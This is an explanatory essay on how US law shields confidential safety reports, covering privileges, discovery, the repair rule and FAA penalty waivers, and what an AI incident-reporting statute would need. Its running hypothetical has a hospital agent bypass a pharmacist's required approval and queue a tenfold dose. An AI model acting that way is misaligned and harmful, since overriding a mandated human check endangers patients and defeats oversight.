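# Legal Protections for Confidential Safety Reports, and What an AI Reporting Law Would Need

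## Who can use a safety report against its author

A safety report describes an accident, error, near miss or hazard to a body that collects such reports to prevent harm. Pilots send them to aviation agencies, and hospitals send them to patient safety organizations listed by the US health department. A useful report often contains an admission, so in several fields US law limits what others may do with it. Depending on the field, a regulator waives the penalty, a court keeps the report from a plaintiff, or an agency withholds it from the public. California, New York and Illinois now require frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report certain serious events. Legislators therefore face a question about AI that arose earlier in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, namely who may use a report against the person or company that made it.

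In a hypothetical case, an AI developer supplies a hospital with an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to prepare medication orders. One night the agent bypasses the pharmacist's required approval for a dose change and queues ten times the right amount of a blood thinner. A nurse notices in time. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines such an event, which could have caused harm but did not, as a near miss. The next morning an engineer at the developer writes a two-page report about it. In one sentence, the engineer admits that the team saw the agent skip an approval step during testing in March and decided not to delay the release.

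That sentence is the most valuable one in the report for anyone trying to prevent a repeat. A plaintiff's lawyer would also show it to a jury if the same fault killed a patient at another hospital eight months later.

### Six readers and their routes

| Who wants the report | Legal route | Tool that blocks it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Enforcement action, ending in a fine or an order | Enforcement immunity, sanction waiver or use restriction | Private lawsuits, and usually prosecution |
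| A prosecutor | Grand jury subpoena or search warrant | A bar on use in prosecutions, or an evidentiary privilege that holds in criminal cases | Proof of the same facts from other evidence |
| An injured plaintiff | Discovery | Evidentiary privilege, or a statutory bar on discovery | Questions to witnesses, and the agent's own logs |
| A journalist | Request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to the agency holding the report | FOIA exemption | Leaks, and documents filed in open court |
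| A competitor | A FOIA request, or discovery in a lawsuit of its own | FOIA exemption for trade secrets; protective order | Whatever the agency chooses to publish |
| The engineer's employer | Discipline or dismissal, with no court involved | A ban on retaliation, or a channel that hides the engineer's name | Action on misconduct the employer discovers by itself |

The protections against regulators differ in strength. Enforcement immunity means a report will not lead to its author being punished. Under a sanction waiver, the regulator may still find and record the violation but imposes no penalty. A use restriction lets the regulator receive the information but not use it for stated purposes, such as fines.

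Each of these tools protects against a different use of the report. If the regulator promises not to fine the developer, the dead patient's family can still demand the two pages in a lawsuit. A FOIA exemption lets an agency refuse a records request, but it does not by itself defeat a court order to produce the same record. An evidentiary privilege is a right to refuse to disclose a communication in legal proceedings, even when it is relevant. It does not protect an engineer from a manager who has read the report and wants someone to blame. A promise of secrecy with no legal protection behind it is weaker than any of these tools. The US Supreme Court held in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that the First Amendment does not excuse a newspaper reporter from answering a grand jury's questions, whatever the reporter has promised a source.

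The US Supreme Court case *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) arose after a drug manufacturer discovered that a foreign subsidiary was paying government officials to win business. The company's general counsel sent a questionnaire to managers abroad and interviewed employees. In March 1976 the company voluntarily sent a report to the securities regulator and a copy to the tax authority, the IRS. The IRS immediately opened an investigation, and by November it was also demanding the questionnaires and interview notes.

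### How a document reaches a courtroom

Plaintiffs are the main concern for most companies because discovery is so broad. In discovery, each side of a lawsuit can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions. Rule 26, in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, entitles a party to any nonprivileged matter relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. This includes internal chat. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in October 2025 to produce Slack messages about deleting a library of pirated books. According to the order, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025), lawyers belonged to the Slack channel, but their only contribution to those messages was that one of them renamed the channel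 from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear".

Drafting the account with a chatbot would not help the engineer either. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff rejected a defendant's claim of privilege over documents the defendant had made with Anthropic's model Claude. The defendant had intended the documents for his lawyers and did share them, but Claude is not an attorney, as Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) explains.

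Admissibility is separate from discovery and concerns what the judge lets the jury see. Under Rule 26, information need not be admissible to be discoverable. If a statute provides only that a safety report "shall not be admitted in evidence," the plaintiff's lawyer can still read it, learn about the March test, and look for the test logs and the people who ran the test. To prevent this, the statute must bar discovery too.

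A party that withholds a document as privileged has to say so and describe the document well enough for the other side to contest the claim, so the plaintiff learns that a report exists. If the parties disagree, the judge can read the disputed papers in private (in camera review) and then rule. A strong enough need can override some privileges. According to FindLaw's summary of *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the needs of a criminal trial outweighed the president's claim of privilege, and it sent his tapes to a judge for this kind of review.

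For good cause, a court may issue a protective order that forbids discovery of a matter altogether or allows it only on certain terms, such as sealing filings, limiting who may read the material, or specifying how a trade secret is revealed. These terms protect a report's author well against a competitor, but much less against an injured plaintiff, whose lawyer will usually be allowed to read the report.

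Waiver is the loss of a privilege, commonly by showing the protected material to an outsider. Safety reports are written for outsiders, so they carry this risk. Rule 502, in the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Article V. Privileges* (2023), limits how far a waiver extends for lawyers' papers. Suppose the developer gives a federal agency its lawyer's memo on the dosing error, and doing so waives the privilege. The waiver extends to the rest of the lawyer's file only if the company waived intentionally, the other papers concern the same subject, and fairness requires reading them together. But the rule covers only attorney-client communications and material prepared for litigation. The committee that drafted it left waiver of every other privilege to judge-made law. A statute creating a new privilege for AI safety reports would therefore need a clause providing that sending the report to the agency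 does not waive the privilege.

A company can also waive a privilege by what it argues. Judge Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had lost its privilege over lawyers' messages about the deleted books. *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2026) set that ruling aside. OpenAI had stated in letters that it deleted two datasets "due to non-use", which did not waive the privilege because it revealed a reason but no legal advice. OpenAI's denial that it had infringed willfully did not waive the privilege either. But if OpenAI had claimed a good-faith belief that its conduct was lawful, it would have opened its lawyers' advice to the plaintiffs. The same rule would apply to a developer that defended the dosing lawsuit by pointing to its lawyers' approval of the release.

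Federal courts develop their own law of privilege, but under Rule 501 they apply state privilege law to civil claims that rest on state law, as the family's negligence suit would. A privilege that federal judges recognize might give no protection in that suit, which is a strong reason to put the protection in a federal statute that expressly binds state courts.

### The report and the facts in it

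Even a perfect privilege would not protect the facts of the March test. In *Upjohn*, the US Supreme Court refused the IRS the questionnaires and interview notes because employees had given the information to the company's lawyers in confidence, so that the company could get legal advice. But the Court added that the privilege covers communications and not the underlying facts. A client cannot be forced to reveal what they and their lawyer said to each other, but they cannot withhold a relevant fact just because they told the lawyer about it. The IRS could still question the employees, whose names Upjohn had provided, and had already interviewed about 25 of them.

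In the invented case, the plaintiff's lawyer could not obtain the two pages if a privilege covered them. The lawyer could still ask the engineer under oath whether the agent had ever skipped an approval step before release, and the engineer would have to answer. The lawyer could also obtain the test logs, since they existed before anyone wrote a report.

Litigants misread this distinction in both directions. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former Colorado deputy sheriff who argued in 2025 that a county lawyer's interview notes were open to discovery because they were mostly factual. The court ruled that the plaintiff could get the facts by questioning the witnesses, but could not read what they had told the lawyer. OpenAI made the opposite mistake when its counsel told a witness not to answer a question about nonprivileged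 facts behind the deletion, an instruction Stein called improper.

If the facts come out anyway, a privilege mostly protects the candid parts of a report: the engineer's guess at the cause, the admission in the engineer's own words, and the list of things the team should have done. It also keeps a plaintiff from getting everything in one place. This matters because a plaintiff who has never heard of the March test may not think to ask about it.

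### Why courts keep privileges narrow

The clearest argument for privilege comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). An Illinois police officer shot and killed a man, then had about 50 counseling sessions with a social worker. The man's family sued and asked for the social worker's notes. The officer and the social worker refused to disclose them, the trial judge told jurors they could presume the notes were unfavorable to the officer, and the jury awarded the family $545,000. The Supreme Court sided with the officer. It reasoned that without a privilege, people in the officer's position would not speak freely to a therapist, so the admissions that plaintiffs hope to find would be "unlikely to come into being". On this reasoning, courts lose nothing by excluding the evidence, because it would not exist without the privilege.

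A much older principle weighs against this. Chief Justice Burger (1980) wrote in *Trammel v. United States* that privileges contravene the public's "right to every man's evidence", so courts must construe them strictly. A man accused of importing heroin wanted to stop his wife from testifying, and her testimony was nearly all of the prosecution's case. The Court narrowed the old privilege and let the wife decide whether to testify. When the Court recognized the therapist's privilege sixteen years later, the dissenters objected that it would sometimes make the courts instruments of injustice, a complaint that Chan takes up in *Jaffee v. Redmond*. In the invented case, the injustice would fall on the dead patient's family, who might lose their suit for lack of one sentence.

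The reasoning in *Jaffee* depends on a guess about behavior, and that guess is less secure for a safety report than for therapy. A developer whose agent nearly poisoned a patient has its own reasons to find out why, and would probably produce some account of the night under any rule. The government argued similarly in *Upjohn* that fear of liability was enough to send companies to their lawyers. The US Supreme Court replied that the depth and quality of their investigations would suffer without protection. The same seems true of the engineer's report, which would still exist but might omit the sentence about March. The evidence is mixed on how far protection affects reporting in practice.

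In both *Jaffee* and *Upjohn*, the Court said that a privilege has to be predictable. In *Jaffee* it refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence against privacy in each case, because then nobody could know in advance whether a conversation was protected. In *Upjohn* it called an uncertain privilege "little better than no privilege at all", but declined to set general rules for future cases, over Burger's objection. Congress had made a similar choice in 1975, when it replaced the list of nine privileges in the draft Federal Rules of Evidence, including one for required reports, with an instruction for courts to develop the law. A firm rule for safety reports therefore has to come from a legislature.

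### Whose report, and whether the law compels it

An engineer who writes a safety report may fear dismissal and perhaps prosecution, while a developer that writes one has more to fear from fines, lawsuits and the press. A protection written for one can leave the other unprotected or even worse off. The privilege in *Upjohn* belonged to the company, and a company in that position may waive it and give its employees' words to a prosecutor in the hope of leniency. A rule that shields the engineer from punishment does not prevent the report from being used in a lawsuit against the developer.

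Aviation deals with individuals separately. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programs at the Federal Aviation Administration for different groups of workers, including pilots, dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians. They also find that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because a voluntary channel to a regulator fails if fear of a fine deters the people who should use it. They suggest building separate systems for the two purposes.

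When reporting is voluntary, the state offers protection in exchange for information it might never otherwise see. When the law requires a report, the state can punish anyone who fails to file, so it has less reason to offer protection. Some protection may still be worth granting, because the state can more easily force people to file than to be candid. Forcing people to supply evidence against themselves also raises a question of fairness. The Fifth Amendment partly answers it for individuals, who may refuse to incriminate themselves, but corporations have no such right.

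Sharing safety information voluntarily can trigger a duty to report it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments from formal notice to an authority. It warns against sharing arrangements that trigger reporting duties by accident. If the developer passed the engineer's two pages to its peers as a courtesy, and the law treated that as the moment the company knew of a reportable event, the time limit for a compulsory report would start then.

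## What courts protect when no statute applies

If the legislature does nothing, the developer in the hypothetical case must rely on general law to keep the engineer's two-page report from the dead patient's family. Its lawyers could invoke the self-critical analysis privilege, the evidence rule on repairs made after an accident, attorney-client privilege, or work-product protection. All of these protect a company that has already hurt someone better than one that reports a near miss.

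### The privilege for self-criticism

After Frank Bredice died in 1966, the administrator of his estate sued Doctors Hospital in Washington for malpractice and asked for the minutes of any staff meeting about the death. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused the request. The hospital's accrediting body expected doctors to review deaths, infections and diagnostic errors at least monthly, and the doctors took part on the understanding that their remarks would stay confidential. Judge Corcoran reasoned that no doctor would criticize a colleague if the criticism might come up in a malpractice suit, so disclosing the minutes would end the meetings. He had heard testimony from one doctor and cited no data. The privilege was qualified, so a plaintiff could overcome it by showing extraordinary circumstances.

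Lawyers came to call this the self-critical analysis privilege and argued for it in other kinds of cases. The Environmental Law Reporter (1995) lists rulings that extended it to a defense contractor's review of its own hiring, to accounting records and to academic peer review. In medicine, legislatures largely took over from the courts by passing peer-review statutes.

Courts that accept the self-critical analysis privilege usually set four conditions. The document must come from a party's critical analysis of itself. The public must have a strong interest in the free flow of such information, and disclosure must be likely to reduce that flow. The party must also have expected the document to stay confidential and kept it confidential. Even then, the privilege covers only opinions and recommendations, not facts.

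The four conditions appear in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the leading decision against the privilege. Kevin Dowling, first mate of a cruise ship in Hawaii, slipped on the deck and seriously injured his back. He blamed oil leaking from a mooring fitting and asked for about a year's minutes of the ship's safety committee. The company produced redacted excerpts from four meetings and withheld the rest. The trial judge upheld the privilege, and the jury found for the company. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered a new trial and told the company to hand over the minutes.

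The appeals court did not believe that disclosure would stop routine safety reviews. Companies hold them to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations, and carmakers kept testing their cars even after an internal cost memo exposed Ford to very large punitive damages. The judges also doubted that anyone had meant the minutes to be secret, since identifying hazards is of little use if nobody is told about them. Withholding the minutes could also have seriously harmed the plaintiff's case, because such minutes can show whether a company knew of a danger, whether it assigned someone to fix it, and what that person did.

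The March test in the hypothetical case is this kind of review, so under *Dowling* the family would get the records of the test and of the decision not to delay the release.

The Ninth Circuit treated investigations after an accident differently. It thought fear of disclosure was more likely to discourage a candid account of why someone got hurt, and it did not disagree with an earlier ruling that protected the opinions in a railroad's accident report. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts followed that distinction in *In re Block Island Fishing, Inc.* (2018), a case about a tanker's collision with a lobster boat. Judge Burroughs let the tanker's owner withhold the conclusions of its internal investigation. The boat's owner objected that a treaty required such investigations anyway, so disclosure could not deter them. Burroughs answered that a duty to investigate does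 not oblige a company to be thorough or frank. The protection was limited, though, because the tanker's owner had to turn over the facts its investigators had considered, and other witnesses still had to give their own opinions about the cause. The owner also had ten days to explain whether it had kept the report confidential.

A near-miss report is hard to categorize. The engineer is working out why something went wrong, as an accident investigator would. But the patient died eight months later, so in the family's lawsuit the two pages are a pre-accident document showing what the developer knew. A court that accepts *Dowling* would probably order the developer to produce them.

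### Where the privilege stands now

Two years before *Dowling*, the U.S. Supreme Court made new privileges harder to win in *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990). Rosalie Tung, an associate professor, complained of discrimination after the university denied her tenure, and the Commission subpoenaed the confidential peer reviews. The university claimed a privilege for the reviews, and the Court unanimously rejected it. The Court said it was "disinclined" to use its power to create privileges expansively, and was especially reluctant where Congress had considered the competing concerns and provided none. It also declined to assume that most reviewers would become less candid if disclosure became more likely, which is the assumption *Bredice* rests on.

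Some judges have concluded that the decision implicitly rejects the self-critical analysis privilege. Judge Burroughs disagreed in *Block Island*, reasoning that improving safety is a more specific public goal than candor about an organization's staff. Six years after the decision, the Supreme Court recognized a new privilege for therapists in *Jaffee*, so it had not ruled out new privileges altogether.

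Protection under the self-critical analysis privilege varies by court. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* encourages manufacturers to try the privilege, but acknowledges that most federal appeals courts have refused to adopt it wholesale and leave trial judges to decide case by case. In *Felder v. WMATA* (2015), the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., where the doctrine began, protected a transit authority's analysis of an accident even though it appeared in a disciplinary memo. In *Lund v. City of Rockford* (2017), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois called the privilege "moribund."

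The privilege offers almost no protection against a regulator. After a 1999 explosion at a Louisiana alumina plant, the federal mine-safety agency demanded papers from a company committee that had studied the plant's pressure vessels since the late 1970s. The company claimed the privilege and lost in the Fifth Circuit in *In re Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company* (2000). The judges quoted an earlier observation that courts had refused the privilege "with apparent uniformity" when a government agency sought the documents.

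A March 2026 ruling in a private suit, *Guzman v. City of New York*, also denied protection. The estate of a man who died by suicide in custody sued the city, which withheld its review of the death under a "peer-review privilege." The court held that the city had waived any such privilege by claiming it late, and cited many earlier decisions refusing it in civil rights cases. McGuireWoods' *New York City's "Peer Review" Privilege and Alligators in the Sewers* (2026) compares broad versions of the privilege to the urban legend of alligators in the city's sewers.

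State law matters more to the developer, because the family's negligence claim would rest on it. In California, home to several of the largest AI companies, a state appeals court rejected the self-critical analysis privilege in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996) because the state's Evidence Code allows only the legislature to create privileges. Illinois has rejected it too, according to Presnell on Privileges' *self-critical analysis privilege*, a lawyer's index of rulings. *The Privilege Generally*, a chapter on Colorado law, notes that the state's courts have not recognized it.

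A developer could still raise the privilege if sued, and might win. But an engineer deciding how much to write just after an incident cannot know which court will rule or which test it will apply. The Supreme Court warned about this uncertainty in *Upjohn*.

### Two air crashes, two answers

Two rulings on nearly identical airline programs show a further problem for safety reports made to an outside body. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), airline employees report their own mistakes and the hazards they notice to a committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

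An American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. The victims' families asked for 23 documents from ASAP, American's safety reporting program. In *In re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (S.D. Fla. 1997), Judge Marcus first rejected the self-critical analysis privilege because it protects in-house reviews, and pilots had written these reports for a regulator and a union to read. On that reasoning, an organization loses the privilege by sharing reports with outsiders, as it must to take part in such a program.

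Marcus then created a new privilege only for ASAP reports, using the considerations from *Jaffee*. Pilots, the airline and the FAA all gained from frank reports, and the public gained from safer flights. Without protection, courts would gain little evidence, because pilots would stop writing down minor errors that nobody else recorded. The families proposed that the airline hand over the reports under seal with the pilots' names removed. Marcus thought pilots would still hold back if an opponent could use their words in court. The families could overcome the privilege only by showing a specific need for information they could not get elsewhere. Marcus said that earlier reports warning American about the approach to Cali might qualify, since they could prove willful misconduct.

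Comair asked for the same protection after one of its planes crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, killing 49 people. *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (Claims Journal, 2008) recounts that the FAA, Southwest Airlines and a pilots' union supported the request. Comair warned that the program would "wither and die" without a privilege, but Judge Forester of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky ordered disclosure in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, Kentucky, August 27, 2006* (2008). Claims Journal said the reports could now go into evidence, but the dispute was about discovery, not whether they were admissible.

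The law had changed between the two cases. In 1996 Congress had barred the FAA from disclosing voluntarily submitted safety information to the public, and Marcus took that statute as a sign of national support for confidential reporting. The FAA later issued a regulation under the statute that expressly allowed court-ordered disclosure. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) explains that Forester distinguished *Cali* partly because it came before that regulation. Forester also read the statute as concerned only with release to the "general public," which does not include a plaintiff's lawyer bound by a confidentiality order. Forester wrote that Comair should take the matter to the FAA or Congress if disclosure to litigants endangered air safety.

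The judges also disagreed about how pilots would behave. Marcus thought a confidentiality order would not reassure them, while Forester found Comair's policy arguments unconvincing. But the regulation probably mattered most. That explanation also fits the tenure case, where the Supreme Court treated Congress's decision to grant limited confidentiality as a reason not to add more. A law that keeps AI safety reports from the public but doesn't mention lawsuits could therefore leave developers in a weaker position in court than having no confidentiality law, because judges may treat the omission as deliberate.

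Forester's compromise, disclosure under a confidentiality order, can also harm safety, because the plaintiffs can read the report but other operators can't learn from it. Rapoport and Teich (2011), in *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation*, describe a lawsuit over a 1994 USAir crash that killed 37 people in a thunderstorm at Charlotte. The government produced the storm-avoidance rules of other airlines, including American Airlines, and a protective order kept them from the public. In 1999 an American jet crashed in a storm at Little Rock, killing 11. American's rules did not contain the three-mile margin that an industry training guide had recommended since 1987. A lawyer involved in both cases had to ask the Charlotte court to lift its order before the Little Rock parties could use the documents. Rapoport and Teich represent crash victims and oppose court secrecy, but their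 example still illustrates the risk.

### Repairs after the harm

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence addresses a different fear, that a jury will treat fixing a problem as admitting fault. The rule keeps out evidence of later measures that would have made the earlier injury or harm less likely. Its drafters meant it to cover repairs, new safety devices, changes to company rules and the dismissal of employees.

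The rule covers only measures taken after the injury. Congress and the Supreme Court settled this through a 1997 amendment, which also extended the rule to product liability. The plaintiff may not use such a measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The plaintiff may use it for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes these points, proving who owned or controlled the thing that caused the harm or that a precaution was feasible.

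Rule 407 governs admissibility, not discovery, so the family's lawyer can still demand every document about the fix and question the people who made it.

Many courts also distinguish a fix from the investigation that led to it. In *In re Aircrash in Bali* (1989), the Ninth Circuit held that a report on an accident is not itself a remedial measure, and the First Circuit took the same view of post-accident tests in *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992). The reasoning is that a report explains what happened but does not by itself make anything safer. The contrary argument is that nobody can fix a fault without first finding it, so disclosing the investigation discourages the repair. The Ninth Circuit had come close to accepting this argument in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), where it treated a police disciplinary investigation as a remedial measure. Under the narrower reading,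 the jury may read an engineer's explanation of why the old safeguard failed, even though it does not hear about the new one.

California's version of the rule excludes evidence of a later fix only when it is offered to prove negligence or culpable conduct. Strict liability requires neither, since it makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took care. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a strict liability case, the state's supreme court therefore let a jury hear that a manufacturer had switched from aluminum to stronger iron for a gearbox housing. The court reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a defect in place and risk many more lawsuits just to avoid creating evidence in one. Federal courts, including those in California, generally apply the federal rule and exclude the same evidence, so whether a jury learns of a fix can depend on whether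 the case is heard in state or federal court.

Courts developed these rules for physical products and workplaces. If the developer changes its agent because of the two incidents, we can mostly only infer how courts would apply the rules to a trained model.

| What the family offers as proof of fault | Likely result under the federal rule | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| A block, added after the death, on dose changes without a pharmacist's approval | Excluded | Fairly firm: it resembles a new safety device |
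| The same block, added after the near miss but before the death | Rule 407 does not exclude it | Firm: the measure came before the injury |
| Retraining after the death, so that the agent respects approval steps | Probably excluded | Untested |
| A new model, already scheduled, that happens to skip approvals less often | Unclear, since the rule does not say whether the motive matters | Untested |
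| Tests after the death that measure how often the old model skipped approvals | Admissible in courts that separate investigation from repair | Untested for AI models |
| A lock that the hospital installed on its own initiative | Usually admissible against the developer | Well supported for other products |

The case in the second row is the difficult one for safety policy. If a developer patches its agent the week after the near miss, and the patient later dies at a hospital that has not installed the update, Rule 407 does not exclude evidence of the patch. The developer may want the jury to hear about the patch as evidence of care, but it would also show that the developer knew of the fault and could fix it.

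Even a fix made after the death could be used against the developer if it disputes feasibility. AI developers often say that nobody can fully control what a model does. If this developer told the jury that it could not have made the agent respect the approval step, the family could respond with evidence that retraining did so a month later.

### Sending the inquiry through lawyers

A company that wants more certainty usually asks its lawyers to run the investigation. Attorney-client privilege then covers what employees tell the lawyers, as it did in *Upjohn*. Work-product protection separately covers documents prepared in anticipation of litigation. A plaintiff can overcome this protection by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship, although courts give a lawyer's own opinions stronger protection.

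Both protections depend on why someone created the document, and people create safety reports to prevent accidents. In *Kaiser*, the Fifth Circuit asked whether the "primary motivating purpose" was to help with possible litigation, and found that the pressure-vessel papers did not meet that test. The Texas Supreme Court's test, as HFW describes it, is easier for a company to meet after a serious accident. The company must have investigated to prepare for a lawsuit, and a reasonable person must have seen a substantial chance of one, which the severity of the accident can help to show. A near miss has no victim and usually no prospect of a lawsuit, so a report of one would often fail this test too.

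The Capital One data breach case shows how strict the purpose test can be. The bank had retained Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, in November 2015 so that it could respond quickly to an incident, according to Willkie's *Capital One ordered to produce forensic report of data breach investigation* (2020). After an intruder took customer data in March 2019, the bank hired outside lawyers, who signed a new agreement with Mandiant, and Mandiant wrote its report for them. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* (2020) notes that this arrangement appeared to follow standard practice. Customers sued and asked for the report.

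A magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to produce its data breach report in May 2020, and District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order in June. To withhold the report, Capital One had to show that it would not have existed in substantially the same form without the litigation, according to the test in Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege*. The bank could not show this. *District Court Affirms Need to Turn Over Data Breach Report* notes that the new agreement for the report asked for the same analysis as a 2015 agreement. Capital One had also given the report to about fifty employees and four regulators, which made it look like an ordinary business document.

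The obvious response is to make the lawyers' report different from the one the engineers would have written. A company can run two inquiries and send the frank report only to its lawyers. It can restrict who reads the findings, leave out the recommendations, or ask for a spoken briefing instead of a report. Each step strengthens the claim to protection but makes it harder for the people who maintain the system to learn what went wrong. In the hypothetical case, a careful lawyer would keep the sentence about the March test out of anything the agent's designers or another developer might read.

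It also matters that the engineer wrote the two pages the next morning, before any lawyer had asked for them. Judge Rakoff accepted that the defendant who used Claude had been preparing for litigation and had drawn on what his lawyers told him, as Debevoise notes. Rakoff still refused work-product protection because the lawyers had not requested the documents and the documents did not reflect their strategy, according to Cohen & Gresser's *SDNY Rules That AI-Generated Documents Are Not Privileged*.

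Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that gives a regulator a privileged attorney-client communication also waives the privilege against private plaintiffs. Work-product protection survives some disclosures, but often not disclosure to an agency that may become an opponent. A developer that relies on these protections therefore has good reason not to send its report to a safety body.

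## Waiving penalties for people and companies that report themselves

A regulator can encourage safety reports by waiving its own penalties. The FAA has done this since 1975 through its Aviation Safety Reporting Program, which lets anyone, including pilots, mechanics and cabin crew, report hazards and their own mistakes to NASA. A pilot who broke a rule by accident and reported it in time can usually keep flying.

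Two documents of different legal weight set out the bargain. The first, 14 CFR 91.25, is a regulation that forbids the FAA from using these reports "or information derived therefrom" in any enforcement action, unless the information concerns a crime or an accident. Read literally, it also stops the FAA from using a report to find other evidence.

The second document is an advisory circular, a published statement of agency policy. The current version, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), is numbered 00-46F. It contains a sanction waiver for violations that the FAA discovers in some other way, such as from a radar recording or an inspection. The waiver spares the pilot a civil penalty or a suspension, though not the finding of a violation, on four conditions:

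1. The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the person lacks the qualifications or competence to hold a license.
3. The FAA has not found, in any earlier enforcement action, that the person broke an aviation safety rule in the five years before the event.
4. The person proves that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

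The program therefore includes an independent-source rule, which allows facts to be used if they are proved from something other than the protected report. The rule matters because the FAA usually has other information about an event when it investigates a pilot, according to Air Facts Journal.

A finding of a violation has consequences even when the penalty is waived. In *FAA v. Merrell*, an airline pilot had climbed on an instruction meant for another plane. Because the pilot reported the mistake in time, the FAA waived the penalty, but it still litigated the violation up to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit and won. Under the third condition, such a finding can also disqualify a pilot from a later waiver.

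### One flight under the four conditions

On September 8, 2011, Richard Boeta flew a small jet from Sugar Land, Texas, to Palm Beach, Florida. The route used airspace where controllers separate planes vertically by 1,000 feet instead of 2,000, and a plane's operator needs FAA authorization to fly there. USAC Airways had held that authorization for the jet but gave it up in May, after falling out with the firm that employed Boeta, and nobody had told him. FAA inspectors met the plane when it landed.

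The circular then in force gave Boeta until September 18 to report to NASA, and he met the deadline. There had been no crime or accident, and the FAA did not dispute his record or competence. The FAA also did not need his report, since the inspectors had USAC's current paperwork from an FAA database. The only remaining condition was the first, that the violation be inadvertent. The FAA suspended him for 60 days. An administrative law judge upheld the suspension, and so did the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals. The NTSB reasoned that Boeta had chosen not to check the authorization before takeoff, so his violation was not inadvertent.

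### What "inadvertent" means

The NTSB drew on the Ninth Circuit's 1982 decision in *Ferguson v. National Transp. Safety Bd*. On July 31, 1979, a Western Airlines Boeing 737 bound for Sheridan, Wyoming, landed in nearby Buffalo instead. The captain, Lowell Ferguson, learned of the mistake when the nose wheel sank into the ground past the runway. Ferguson had more than 12,000 hours of flying and a clean record. Neither pilot had flown to Sheridan before, and each thought the other had. Ferguson had not used the radio aids that would have identified the airport, or asked why the runway lacked the approach lights that Sheridan had.

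Ferguson hadn't meant to land in the wrong town. He argued that the circular covered him because a new version, which had taken effect that month, no longer expressly excluded reckless conduct. The court held that reckless conduct cannot be "inadvertent and not deliberate" and upheld a 60-day suspension.

The court defined an inadvertent act as one that does not result from a purposeful choice. Someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently. Someone who spills it by setting the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if they did not mean to spill it, because they chose where to put the cup. A pilot who flies at the wrong height after misreading the altimeter has also acted inadvertently, but a pilot who chose not to look at it has not.

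In *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge Wiener (2016) of the Fifth Circuit quoted the coffee-cup passage but ruled for the pilot. No regulation required pilots to recheck an operator's authorization before each flight, so Wiener thought that failing to do so did not turn an honest mistake into a choice. The NTSB had once excused a pilot who ran out of fuel four miles short of the airport after failing to look into the tanks. Wiener added that pilots would be less likely to report if the FAA withheld the protection it had promised. Judge Higginson dissented, reasoning that Boeta knew USAC had not dispatched the flight and so had reason to doubt that its authorization still applied.

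Boeta avoided the penalty, but the finding that he had committed a violation stood because the court agreed with the NTSB that his claim that he had relied on others did not excuse it. He then had to win a second ruling, from the Fifth Circuit (2018), on whether the NTSB had properly expunged the suspension. That ruling came in June 2018, almost seven years after the flight.

Other pilots have fared worse. The D.C. Circuit (2009) denied the waiver to a flight instructor who had twice entered a restricted zone without permission, partly because the instructor had experience flying there. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's commentary, describes a case in which the NTSB found that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. Yodice, an aviation lawyer, writes in *Legal Briefing* that the NTSB has also asked whether the pilot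 could have foreseen the problem, a test that is not in the circular. Yodice still considers denials somewhat rare.

The AI developer in the hypothetical case would probably fail this test. The team didn't intend the agent to queue a tenfold dose, but they had seen it skip an approval step in a March test and chose to release it on schedule. That choice looks a lot like setting the cup on the edge of the table. If a regulator learned of the March test from another source, a waiver on aviation's terms probably wouldn't apply. A law meant to encourage reports of such decisions needs a more forgiving standard than "inadvertent".

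### Why the reports go to NASA

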